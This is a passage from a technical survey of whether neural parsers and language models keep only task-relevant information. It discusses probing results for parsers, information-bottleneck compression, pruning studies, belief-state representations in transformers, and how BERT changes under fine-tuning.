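Adding case alone brought the character-based parsers level with the oracles. This suggests that the remaining features contributed little, but in Czech and Russian the characters already revealed gender and number almost perfectly, so annotating them would have added little even if the parsers needed them. The German result is stronger evidence, because case alone was still enough even though the embeddings revealed much less about gender and number. Yet the German encoders kept more of both features than the Czech ones did, at least relative to the baseline, so how much a parser gains from annotations of a feature does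 not predict very well how much of that feature it keeps.

Gender is useful for parsing Czech and Russian. In another experiment, Vania and colleagues gave the parser direct access to the grammatical features of each candidate head and let it learn how much weight to put on each feature. When the parser was finding the head of a nominative noun, it put substantial weight on the candidate's gender and number. Verbs in these languages can agree with their subjects in both, so a match helps identify the right verb.

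An ordinary encoder could use the same clue to work out which words belong together, then pass on the result without the gender. Gender would then be like the dominant colour in the checkerboard task, which the network needs in earlier layers but not in its last layer. The low scores after the encoder would be a sign of targetedness in the stricter sense, because the encoder would be discarding even useful information after using it.

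A parser can also keep useful information without using it well. Vania and colleagues trained one parser to predict case as a second task. For Czech, it predicted case more accurately than a separate tagger did (96.6% against 95.2%). But another parser, which received the tagger's less accurate predictions as input, parsed better, with 91.8% of heads and labels correct against 91.0%. They conclude that training on both tasks made the network encode case but didn't teach it to use case effectively for parsing.

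### Agreement stays with the word that shows it

*What Should/Do/Can LSTMs Learn When Parsing Auxiliary Verb Constructions?* probed a different kind of parser, the transition-based parser, which builds its tree in steps, choosing at each one whether to link two words or read on. The researchers trained such parsers on Catalan, Croatian, Dutch and Finnish, without part-of-speech tags.

They probed the vectors of verbs for agreement (person and number) and transitivity (whether the verb has an object in that sentence). The parser has to link a verb to its object, so transitivity is part of its output. Agreement does not appear in the parse tree and can only serve as a clue. The table gives the probes' average accuracy (%) over the four languages, for verbs without an auxiliary.

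| Source of the vector | Agreement | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common answer | 69.6 | 61.8 |
| Word vectors from a language-modelling method (word2vec) | 69.6 | 64.0 |
| Parser's word embedding | 76.6 | 74.4 |
| Parser's character vector | 96.5 | 72.5 |
| Parser's vector for the word in its sentence | 83.4 | 84.2 |

Agreement is very easy to read from the character vector, since verb endings show it. The LSTM that processes the sentence then makes agreement harder to read and transitivity easier. The article interprets this as partial filtering and suggests that the LSTM uses agreement to detect possible links between words. It also takes the remaining agreement information as a sign that the parser still needs it, although that information may simply be harmless.

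The comparison with word2vec is weak evidence that parsing itself requires these properties. The researchers trained the word2vec vectors on the same small collections of sentences, which may have been too little text for word2vec to learn much about verbs.

Sentences with auxiliary verbs better test whether a parser stores only what it needs. In "She has slept", the auxiliary "has" shows agreement, but the usual annotation makes "slept" the head of both "She" and "has". Knowing that "has" is third person singular might help the parser attach "She" to "slept". Yet probes on the main verb's vector predicted agreement with 71.5% accuracy, no better than the 71.8% from always guessing the most common answer. The same vector did encode transitivity, which probes predicted with 85.6% accuracy against a baseline of 59.4%. Probes on the auxiliary's own vector predicted agreement with 81.9% accuracy.

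The researchers then added a component that merges the auxiliary's vector into the main verb's when the parser links the two. Probes could read agreement from the merged vector 84.6% of the time, but the percentage of words with the correct head and label did not improve (83.0 before, 82.8 after). Leaving agreement out of the main verb's vector had apparently not hurt the parser's accuracy, though the researchers note that the added component may have had drawbacks that cancelled a benefit.

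Another result from the same study suggests that parsers do not tailor what they store very precisely to their task. The researchers also trained parsers on an annotation in which the auxiliary, not the main verb, is the head of the construction, which changes the links the parser must draw to each word. They report that auxiliaries' vectors contained similar information under both annotations, and so did main verbs' vectors. A vector's contents therefore seem to have depended more on the word itself than on the decisions the parser had to make about it.

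Vectors for nearby punctuation marks, which attach to the verb, contained no readable information about agreement and only a little about transitivity. The LSTM therefore does not spread all its information about a verb across the whole sentence, though an untrained LSTM might not either.

### Part-of-speech tags fade with depth

In *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018) probed every layer of four recurrent networks trained for different tasks: a four-layer version of Dozat and Manning's parser, an English-to-German translation encoder, a language model, and a network for semantic role labelling (identifying who did what to whom). One probe predicted each word's part of speech. Others predicted the phrases that contain the word, up to three levels above it in the sentence's phrase structure.

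The table shows accuracy in percent at the networks' input and at their top layer. Guessing each word's most frequent label gives 88.0% for parts of speech and 45.1% for the third-level phrase.

| Network | Part of speech, input | Part of speech, top | Third-level phrase, input | Third-level phrase, top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 99.9 | 89.6 | 46.5 | 71.8 |
| Semantic roles | 87.3 | 53.9 | 44.1 | 54.9 |
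| Translation | 86.2 | 92.0 | 43.6 | 67.5 |
| Language model | 86.1 | 91.7 | 42.5 | 59.7 |

The parser received the correct part-of-speech tags as part of its input. A probe trained to recover those tags from the parser's vectors beat the baseline by 11.9 points at the input but only 1.6 at the top layer, with most of the loss in the last two layers. Over the same four layers, information about larger phrases became easier to recover. A probe for whether two words were linked also improved, from 68% accuracy on the input vectors to 95% on the top layer. The parser seems to use the tags to work out the sentence's structure, which it then keeps.

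Part-of-speech tags are still somewhat useful at the top layer because they overlap with the labels the parser has to predict. For instance, a word that attaches as a determiner is nearly always an article or something similar. This overlap may explain some of a probe's remaining accuracy on parts of speech, so even a parser that kept only what its task needs would not reduce the probe's accuracy to chance.

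Parts of speech remained much easier to read from the networks for translation and language modelling, as one might expect of networks that help produce words. The network for semantic roles ended far below the baseline, which suggests that even the identity of the words was no longer easy to read from its top layer. Blevins and colleagues caution against comparing absolute scores across networks, which differ in size, design and training data. Changes between layers of one network, such as the parser's loss of part-of-speech information, are more reliable evidence, though they still lack an untrained control.

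### Context that parsers collect unasked

Information that looks irrelevant to a parser's formula may still matter to its decisions. The biaffine score for a link uses the vectors of just two words. Older parsers also received hand-designed features of the surrounding tree, such as the candidate's *siblings*, the other words that attach to the same head.

Falenska and Kuhn (2019), in *The (Non-)Utility of Structural Features in BiLSTM-based Dependency Parsers*, tested whether recurrent parsers still need structural features. They trained parsers on ten collections of annotated sentences in nine languages, with and without an LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions. In parsers that score links, adding information about siblings raised the percentage of words given the correct head and label by 0.81 points without the LSTM, but by an insignificant 0.07 points with it. In transition-based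 parsers with an LSTM, a full set of extra features lowered the average percentage from 76.43 to 75.56.

The LSTM had evidently collected the useful context by itself. To find out where this context came from, Falenska and Kuhn measured how strongly each input word $x_i$ influences a vector $v$ that the LSTM produces:

$$\text{impact}(v, i) = 100 \times \frac{\lVert \partial v / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert \partial v / \partial x_j \rVert}.$$

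A word has a high impact if a small change to its input vector changes $v$ a lot. In the transition-based parser, words five positions away from the word $v$ represents had an average impact of less than 2.5%, but the average was about 5% for that word's head or its head's head. Even words fifteen or more positions away had some impact.

They then retrained the parsers with one related word hidden from the LSTM. Among the words that the link-scoring parser's formula does not use directly, hiding a sibling hurt performance most, followed by hiding children and grandparents. Hiding a word also changes the distances between the others, which may have caused some of the drop. Even so, the results make it unlikely that the extra context was surplus. In *What's Going On in Neural Constituency Parsers?*, Gaddy, Stern and Klein (2018) found that the LSTMs in parsers that divide sentences into phrases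 also captured distant context, and that the parsers needed it to perform well.

Finding traces of a sibling in a word's vector with a probe would therefore be weak evidence that the parser stores irrelevant information. The influence of unrelated words is harder to interpret. It may be left over from reading the sentence, or it may help the parser rule those words out as heads. Impact measures how sensitive a vector is to a word, so it cannot show how many bits of information about that word the vector contains.

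### Extra layers and spare room

If an intermediate network is needed to remove irrelevant information, removing it should make parsing less accurate. Kabra, Lecouteux and Coavoux (2026) tested this in *When Can You Prune Your Network?* with parsers that work directly from recorded speech. An earlier design placed three networks between a pretrained speech encoder and a biaffine parser. Kabra and colleagues removed all three and continued to train the speech encoder together with the parser. The percentage of correct heads and labels rose from 37.7 to 38.9 for Slovenian and from 50.9 to 53.3 for French, but fell from 62.7 to 61.8 for Naija (Nigerian Pidgin).

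They explain this result by saying that an encoder trained along with the parser can adapt its own output, so it does not need another network to do so, while a frozen encoder cannot adapt. They tested this explanation on written transcripts of the speech, using a pretrained text encoder and a single LSTM as the intermediate network. The table again gives the percentage of words with the correct head and label.

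| Text encoder | Intermediate LSTM | Naija | Slovenian | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the parser | no | 83.9 | 71.3 | 72.0 |
| Trained with the parser | yes | 81.7 | 66.1 | 69.8 |
| Frozen | no | 51.5 | 40.9 | 44.8 |
| Frozen | yes | 74.6 | 55.4 | 62.9 |

With a frozen encoder, the LSTM improved accuracy by 14 to 23 points, although its only input was the encoder's output. Processing that output cannot add information about the sentence, so the LSTM must have made existing information easier for the parser to use, partly by combining the vectors of different words.

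Kabra and colleagues also compared the resulting vectors with those of an encoder trained for parsing, on a similarity scale where 100% means a perfect match. The frozen encoder's output scored between 17% and 23%, and the LSTM's output between 32% and 44%. Training for parsing changes the representations a great deal, and the LSTM makes part of the same change. But similarity scores cannot show whether that change discards any information, because a network could get the same scores by strengthening syntactic information and leaving everything else in place.

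Parsing didn't even require all of the encoder's upper layers. Using only 18 of the speech encoder's 24 layers raised the Slovenian score from 38.9 to 40.7, and using 11 of 16 raised the French score from 53.3 to 54.2. For Naija, using 21 of 24 lowered the score by half a point.

Other parsers also have more capacity than they need to reach nearly the same accuracy. When Dozat and Manning halved $r_i$ from 800 numbers to 400, the percentage of correct heads fell only from 95.75 to 95.55. Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez (2018), in *Transition-based Parsing with Lighter Feed-Forward Networks*, found that they could notably shrink the input vectors of simpler parsers, which have no recurrent encoder, with a negligible effect on accuracy. A parser with this much spare capacity has little need to store information economically, and the cross-entropy loss does not penalize stored information unless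 researchers add a penalty for it.

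## Dependency parsers forced to keep less

Li and Eisner (2019), in *Specializing Word Embeddings (for Parsing) by Information Bottleneck*, added such a penalty. They placed a noisy encoder between ELMo's word vectors and a dependency parser and charged for the information that passed through it. Raising the charge let them find out how little a parser can manage with. The system works in four steps:

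1. ELMo, with its weights frozen, turns each word of a sentence into a vector $x_i$ of 1,024 numbers.
2. An encoder with one hidden layer reads $x_i$ and outputs a probability distribution. A random draw from that distribution gives the word's tag $t_i$.
3. A biaffine parser reads the sequence of tags and predicts the tree. It never receives the words or ELMo's vectors.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the parser together to lower the parsing loss plus the penalty.

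In the continuous version, a tag is a list of $d$ numbers, and the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each. In the discrete version, a tag is one of $k$ symbols, so it can carry at most $\log_2 k$ bits per word, or 6 bits when $k = 64$.

### Two bounds that make the penalty computable

Li and Eisner minimise $-I(Y;T) + \beta\, I(X;T)$, where $X$ is the sentence, $T$ its tags and $Y$ its tree. A large $\beta$ here means strong compression, whereas in the bottleneck formula given earlier it means weak compression. Neither term is practical to compute, so they replace each with a bound, using a method from *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016).

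The information about the input is

$$I(X;T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(t \mid x)}{p(t)}\right].$$

The encoder supplies $p(t \mid x)$, but finding $p(t)$, the overall distribution of tags, would mean averaging over every possible sentence. The method substitutes a simple distribution $r(t)$. The resulting error is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that is never negative:

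$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(t \mid x)\,\|\,r(t))\big] - I(X;T) = \mathrm{KL}(p(t)\,\|\,r(t)) \ge 0.$$

The first term on the left is therefore an upper bound on the information, and lowering it pushes the true value down too.

The information about the tree is $I(Y;T) = H(Y) + \mathbb{E}[\log p(y \mid t)]$. Computing $p(y \mid t)$ exactly would mean considering every sentence that could have produced those tags. The parser's own prediction $q(y \mid t)$ takes its place, and the error is again a KL divergence:

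$$I(Y;T) - \big(H(Y) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(y \mid t)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(y \mid t)\,\|\,q(y \mid t))\big] \ge 0.$$

This gives a lower bound. Since training cannot change $H(Y)$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(y \mid t)] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(t \mid x)\,\|\,r(t))\big],$$

which is the parser's usual cross-entropy plus a charge for every tag distribution that differs from $r$.

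Suppose that $r$ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that one number in a tag has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The penalty for that number is $\tfrac12(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$ *nats*, units of about 1.44 bits. If $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the penalty is 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits. If $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every word, the number is pure noise and the penalty is zero. In the earlier toy example, a useless feature kept a strength of 0.4 because it occupied an empty dimension. With this penalty and $\sigma = 1$, the feature would add 0.08 nats whenever it equalled 1, and training would shrink its strength towards zero.

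### How much information the tags carry

Li and Eisner used collections of 98,000 to 549,000 annotated words in nine languages and kept only sentences of up to 30 words. They varied $\beta$ from 0.000001 to 10. They report that the uncompressed vectors held about 401 nats (578 bits) per word. Continuous tags of 256 numbers held about 24 nats (35 bits) per word at $\beta = 0.001$ and 0.07 nats (0.1 bits) at $\beta = 1$.

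A 30-word sentence from a vocabulary of 10,000 words carries at most 399 bits, so the larger figures, such as 578 bits for one word, are implausible as literal counts. Li and Eisner attribute such large values to the tags being continuous, and add that their reported values are upper bounds. Identifying one word from that vocabulary takes about 13 bits, so even 35 bits would be more than enough. The fall from 578 to 35 therefore does not prove that the tags lost any particular information.

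Parsing improved as the penalty weakened and the tags carried more information, but with diminishing returns. For a given amount of information, tags of 5 numbers did about as well as tags of 256. The longer tags were noisier, so the penalty limited the information in a tag without limiting how many numbers it contained.

### Parsing from compressed vectors

The main comparison covers five kinds of input to the parser. The "plain network" is the same encoder as the penalised one, with 256 outputs but no noise. "Gold tags" are part-of-speech tags assigned by annotators. Each figure is the percentage of words with the correct head and label, and the last row is the average over the nine languages.

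| Language | ELMo vector | Plain network | Penalised network | Gold tags | 64 learned tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 75.1 | 75.9 | 77.9 | 65.2 | 67.2 |
| Chinese | 70.9 | 73.4 | 75.4 | 51.0 | 59.1 |
| English | 82.4 | 83.9 | 85.1 | 71.2 | 74.2 |
| French | 78.4 | 81.6 | 82.8 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| Hindi | 87.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| Italian | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 77.9 | 78.1 |
| Portuguese | 81.3 | 82.1 | 83.6 | 74.3 | 71.0 |
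| Russian | 78.3 | 80.0 | 81.4 | 66.2 | 65.1 |
| Spanish | 80.8 | 83.5 | 83.7 | 73.9 | 72.5 |
| Average | 80.1 | 81.6 | 82.6 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Li and Eisner conclude that the penalised network beats the alternatives in eight of the nine languages, but it only ties with the plain network in Italian, and its lead in Spanish is not statistically significant. On average it gains 2.5 points over the uncompressed vectors. The plain network gains 1.5 points with no penalty on information, so the penalty accounts for the remaining point. Principal component analysis, which shortens the vectors to 256 numbers without regard to parsing, lowers the average to 79.1%.

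The 64 learned tags beat the gold tags in six languages. Li and Eisner describe the two sets as equally fine-grained, but they matched them only on how much randomness remains in a tag once the word's vector is known. The total information in the tags could still differ, and 64 tags can carry more of it than the 17 or fewer gold categories. With either set, the parser also scored about ten points lower than with ELMo's full vectors.

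### Five to eight bits per word

Six bits may still be enough, despite that loss. Kitaev, Lu and Klein got much better results from discrete symbols in *Learned Incremental Representations for Parsing* (2022), which studied constituency parsing, the task of dividing a sentence into nested phrases. They started from GPT-2, a language model that reads from left to right, and replaced its vector for each word with one of a small set of symbols. A second network built the tree from the symbols alone. Unlike Li and Eisner, they trained the language model along with the parser, so it could learn to encode the sentence's structure in the symbols.

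They varied the number of symbols and repeated the experiment with BERT, which reads the whole sentence at once. As a baseline, they assigned symbols by clustering context-free word vectors. The table gives F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases the parser finds.

| Symbols | Maximum bits per word | GPT-2 | BERT | Clustered words |
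|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 68.9 | 69.7 | 52.4 |
| 8 | 3 | 86.3 | 87.4 | 65.9 |
| 16 | 4 | 92.1 | 92.8 | 71.5 |
| 32 | 5 | 93.5 | 94.8 | 79.5 |
| 64 | 6 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 83.2 |
| 256 | 8 | 94.5 | 95.4 | 85.9 |

These limits are exact because a choice among 256 symbols carries at most 8 bits. The same architecture normally passes on 512 numbers of 32 bits each, or 16,384 bits per word. On the final test set, the parser limited to 8 bits per word scored an F1 of 94.97 with GPT-2, while a parser that combined GPT-2 with further layers and had no such limit scored 95.10.

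The last column shows that it matters which bits are kept, as well as how many. With 8 bits per word, symbols from clustering scored 8.6 points lower than those learned with GPT-2 and 9.5 points lower than those learned with BERT. But part of that gap arises because clustering ignores context and gives a word the same symbol in every sentence.

### What the tags keep and lose

Li and Eisner did not use part-of-speech tags in training, but the tags their model learned preserved much of the same information. With 64 symbols and $\beta = 0.001$, the learned tags carried 71% of the information in the gold tags, averaged over the nine languages. In English, they recovered 2.7 of the gold tags' roughly 3.6 bits of entropy, or 76%. After compression, the tags distinguished less clearly between common nouns and proper nouns, which take part in similar grammatical relations.

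Gradually lowering $\beta$ showed which distinctions were useful enough to keep first. The English tags began as a single cluster and split into nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Later splits were finer, such as "his" and "my" from "him" and "me". The continuous tags also kept tense, number and transitivity fairly well. Under moderate compression, a classifier could tell transitive from intransitive English verbs from these tags 87% of the time.

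To test whether the tags still identified words, Li and Eisner trained a classifier to predict each word's stem from its tag, such as "play" for "player". The table shows the classifier's error rate in percent for continuous tags made from ELMo's first layer, in the eight languages other than English.

| Language | Stem errors, $\beta = 0.0001$ | Stem errors, $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 26.7 | 89.5 |
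| Chinese | 26.7 | 89.6 |
| French | 25.5 | 66.7 |
| Hindi | 20.5 | 94.6 |
| Italian | 29.9 | 94.7 |
| Portuguese | 32.5 | 93.7 |
| Russian | 38.8 | 94.0 |
| Spanish | 24.0 | 79.8 |

In English, errors were below 15% under light compression and rose to 66% at $\beta = 0.01$. The low error rates in the middle column show that the classifier could find stems when they were readable from the tags. It also had an advantage over the parser because it read the mean of each tag's distribution, without the noise.

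This is good evidence of targeted forgetting, since the same penalty that removed word stems left many grammatical distinctions intact. Li and Eisner conclude that compression removes semantic information, which is a stronger claim than the test supports. The tags could preserve the coarse distinction between cutlery and toppings that a parser needs but not the one between forks and spoons, and the stem classifier would still fail.

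### From successful compression to a surplus

If a parser does at least as well after losing most of the information about its words' stems, the original ELMo vectors held more than the parser needed. This is hardly surprising, because ELMo learned to predict words, which requires far more information about them than their place in a dependency tree. The information that the parser didn't need may still have been necessary for predicting words.

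The evidence about ordinary parsers is weaker, because the penalty acts where information enters the parser, and a parser without it might discard the same details in its LSTM layers. Vania and colleagues found that gender became much harder to read after the encoder in Czech and Russian parsers without the penalty. Li and Eisner did not look for word stems in the parser's later layers, with or without the penalty.

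In their results, stems remained fairly readable from the encoder's output when the penalty was very light. Removing the penalty would presumably leave at least as much stem information, so parsing loss alone probably does not make this small network filter out word identity. That is evidence against Dozat and Manning's suggestion that small networks in a parser strip away irrelevant information, although their networks come after the LSTM and may behave differently.

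Equal or better accuracy also doesn't prove that everything the penalty removed was useless. A rare verb's identity might help the parser attach the verb's objects correctly, in which case losing it would lower accuracy somewhat. Overall accuracy could still rise if compression reduced overfitting enough to outweigh that loss.

### Whether the surplus did harm

One could reply that if compression improved accuracy on new sentences, the surplus must have been hurting the parser, and ordinary training had failed to remove it. For example, if the name "Kim" occurs three times in a small training set, always as an object, a parser with access to the name may learn to predict that "Kim" is an object even where it is not. It cannot make that mistake if its input shows only that the word is a noun.

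The plain network is the right comparison because it differs from the penalised one only in having no noise. The average gain of one point supports the reply. The gain was also larger where there was less data, averaging 1.5 points in the three smallest collections (Russian, Chinese and English) and 0.3 in the three largest (Spanish, French and Hindi). With nine languages this could be a coincidence, but overfitting should produce this pattern.

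In *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2021) found further support by applying the same kind of penalty while training pretrained language models further on small datasets. The penalty reduced overfitting. In a task that tests whether one sentence follows from another, it also improved results on 13 of 15 test sets that differed from the training data.

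However, noise can help for reasons other than removing irrelevant content. Like dropout, it stops a parser from relying on exact values, even in a useful feature. Li and Eisner did not compare their penalty with equally strong ordinary regularisation. Alemi and colleagues did so on handwritten digits, and their penalty cut the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13%, while dropout cut it only to 1.34%. Yet their best networks kept roughly 10 to 100 bits about each image, by the same kind of upper bound, although naming the digit takes only 3.3 bits. In practice, the best amount of information to keep may therefore be well above the minimum.

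The encoder learned its own noise level. As the penalty approached zero, training drove the noise towards zero too, which made the network nearly deterministic. So the ordinary loss favoured more precision in that layer, the opposite of what information minimisation would predict.

Kitaev and colleagues' results suggest that a surplus can also be harmless. With BERT, their model scored 95.55 on the test set when limited to discrete symbols and 95.59 without the limit, so removing the surplus made no noticeable difference. A fixed set of symbols may, however, affect overfitting differently than noise does.

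### Bottlenecks in current language models

Researchers have since added bottlenecks to much larger models, mainly to improve their behaviour. *Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning* (2025) uses one when training language models that also process images, to make them less sensitive to superficial changes in the input. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow* (2025) restricts the visual information that reaches a language model, to reduce false descriptions of images. Both methods are based on the assumption that ordinary training leaves in too much irrelevant detail.

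Researchers disagree about whether language models need the penalty to compress well. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports that ordinary pretraining first expands a model's representations and then slowly approaches optimal compression, and that models closer to the optimum tend to do better on six benchmarks. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cautions that nothing guarantees that models will reach the optimum, and that a model's output may contain information irrelevant to its prediction. Even a perfectly compressed language model could keep a lot of information that parsing doesn't need, because the optimum in *Learning is Forgetting* is defined for predicting the text that follows, and almost any detail of a passage can help with that.

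## Language models before and after fine-tuning

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, at every position in a text. Its loss on a text $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n-1} \log q(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

With this objective, the model may need almost any property of the text, even the colour of a sofa. A story may mention "the green sofa" ten pages after the sofa first appears, and a model that can still find the colour will give "green" a higher probability. A character's gender and the author's spelling habits also help the model predict later words.

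A model can use a detail without storing it in every vector. Transformers use attention to read the vectors of earlier positions, so the current token's vector doesn't have to hold the whole passage. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, points out that predicting one token usually requires only a few earlier tokens, although nobody can tell in advance which ones. A model could therefore keep the sofa's colour at the position where the story mentions it and leave it out almost everywhere else.

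### Pruning away what prediction does not need

*The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2021) proposes that language models rediscover the structures linguists describe because predicting words well requires them. Alternatively, grammar might be in the vectors only because the models have more weights than the task requires. To try to distinguish these explanations, the researchers used pruning, which deletes weights. They reasoned that pruning should remove whatever prediction can do without. If the grammar that probes detect depends on surplus weights, the probes' scores should fall while the model still predicts well.

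They pruned a six-layer version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and CoVe, an LSTM encoder trained to translate English into German:

1. Train the network from random weights.
2. Delete the weights closest to zero.
3. Reset the remaining weights to their random starting values and train again.
4. Freeze the result and probe it.

Both models could lose up to 60% of the prunable weights without much harm to their loss. Before pruning, the probes had these scores, where 1 is perfect:

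| Property | CoVe | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.936 | 0.951 |
| Named entity | 0.921 | 0.932 |
| Type of phrase | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Links in the dependency tree | 0.726 | 0.719 |

As heavier pruning raised the loss, probe scores usually fell, slowly for parts of speech and faster for phrases. Nikoulina and colleagues take this as support for the hypothesis. But they found no significant relation between loss and any of the four scores among the best CoVe models (p-values from 0.16 to 0.73). They suggest that these models contain more linguistic information than the probes need.

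Deleting weights does not necessarily delete surplus information. A layer that copies 512 numbers unchanged needs only 512 nonzero weights out of a possible 262,144, so it could lose the other 99.8% and still copy every number. Grammar that survives pruning may be necessary for prediction, or it may survive only because it takes few weights to keep.

Another of their experiments suggests that a model can translate well even when grammar is harder to read from its vectors. They trained CoVe with an extra penalty that pushed the angles between the vectors of nearby words towards random values. Some of the resulting models had nearly the best translation loss but only mediocre scores for tree structure. Ordinary training doesn't seem to find such solutions. The penalty applied only to the encoder, so the decoder may have learned to undo some of its effect.

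They also deleted properties from BERT's last layer, using the projection method from amnesic probing, and retrained the output step. The table compares the rise in loss with $\rho$, the entropy of the labels divided by the entropy of the text.

| Deleted labels | $\rho$ | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Parts of speech, 17 tags | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Parts of speech, 50 tags | 0.36 | 0.70 |
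| Parts of speech, 48 tags (another dataset) | 0.42 | 0.87 |

Deleting the labels hurts word prediction more when they reveal more about the text. This is good evidence that word prediction uses information associated with parts of speech, but the relationship isn't specific to grammar. Any labels that the text determines have a $\rho$, including the random tags in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, and deleting those tags would presumably hurt prediction too.

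Nikoulina and colleagues also offer a proof that deleting a property must raise the loss. Let $\sigma$ be the information that a word's vector holds about that word, as a share of the entropy of the whole sentence $W$. Their lower bound on the information lost about the word is

$$(\rho + \sigma - 1)\,H(W),$$

which is positive only if $\rho + \sigma > 1$. The highest $\rho$ they estimated was 0.43, so one word would have to account for 57% of its sentence's entropy. That is hardly possible in a sentence of more than a few words. The theorem therefore tells us little about these labels, and the case for the hypothesis rests on the measurements.

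### Distinctions that only matter later

Researchers can test whether a model keeps exactly what prediction requires only if they know what the text requires. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used sequences generated by hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. Their simplest example cycles through a 0, a 1 and a random bit.

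Someone who starts reading at an unknown point has to work out the position in the cycle. Write $\eta$ for the reader's *belief state*, the list of probabilities for the three positions. After each symbol $x$, the best possible update is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where entry $(i,j)$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the process emits $x$ and moves to state $j$, given that it is in state $i$. Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The table works this out for a few sequences.

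| Read so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random bit | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The best prediction for the next symbol is the same after 01 as after 10, so a minimal representation for predicting only that symbol would merge the two sequences. But if the next symbol is 0, the sequences become 010, which is always followed by 0, and 100, which is always followed by 1. A model that had merged 01 and 10 could only guess the following symbol, with a loss of one bit where a perfect prediction was possible. If the task is to predict the whole sequence, the model therefore needs to keep 01 and 10 apart.

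In the same example, once the reader knows the position in the cycle, the random bits already read no longer help predict later symbols. A sequence of 30 symbols has about 11.6 bits of entropy, 10 of them from random bits. A minimal representation would keep only the position, which takes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two less predictable processes. They recorded the activations for every possible input and fitted a linear map from the activations to the correct belief states. For one process, whose belief states form a fractal, the map recovered the fractal from the last layer's 64 dimensions. The fractal became clearer during training and disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input.

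The other process repeatedly generates two random bits followed by their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the transformer's representations closely matched distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$), but poorly matched distances between next-symbol predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The transformer therefore kept distinctions that don't help predict the next symbol but do help predict later ones.

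These distinctions were hard to find in the last layer, and only a map fitted to all layers together recovered them well. That makes sense because the last layer's vector is used only to predict the next symbol and no later position can use it, so losing a distinction there doesn't make the model's predictions worse. However, a map fitted to several layers also has more numbers to work with, which makes a good fit easier.

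This is better evidence that networks keep what they need than that they filter out the rest. The map picks out only the belief state, so it cannot show whether the other dimensions still hold old random bits. The processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Shai and colleagues expect that belief states for natural language would need more dimensions than a model has, so a language model would have to compress them. Nobody can yet calculate the correct belief states for natural language to compare with the model's.

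### What changes when the task narrows

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a narrower task. The model may then again store information its task doesn't need. For example, a model that only has to determine whether one sentence follows from another can do without much of the information it needed to predict words.

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) tested this on the 12-layer version of BERT in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*. They fine-tuned it separately for inference between sentences (on MNLI), for finding the answer to a question in a passage (on SQuAD), and for dependency parsing with a biaffine classifier like Dozat and Manning's. The table gives the probes' F1 scores for the original BERT and the change in points for each of the other networks. The context-free column shows how well the probes did with only BERT's input vectors.

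| Property | Original BERT | Context-free | Untrained | Inference | Questions | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −9.0 | −13.6 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Type of phrase | 84.4 | −24.1 | −12.9 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Dependency relation | 95.5 | −15.6 | −18.2 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 |
| Semantic role | 92.9 | −13.6 | −15.0 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| Coreference | 95.7 | −5.8 | −6.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
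| Relation between entities | 79.5 | −20.7 | −40.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

Merchant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not make BERT forget linguistic structure. Most of the changes in score are small, and scores vary by about 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs. But the losses look larger relative to BERT's gain over its context-free input. Training on questions removed about a fifth of that gain for semantic roles (2.9 of 13.6 points) and a sixth for dependency relations. Ray Choudhury and Kalra found repeated test items in datasets of this kind, and these repeats may also hide some losses.

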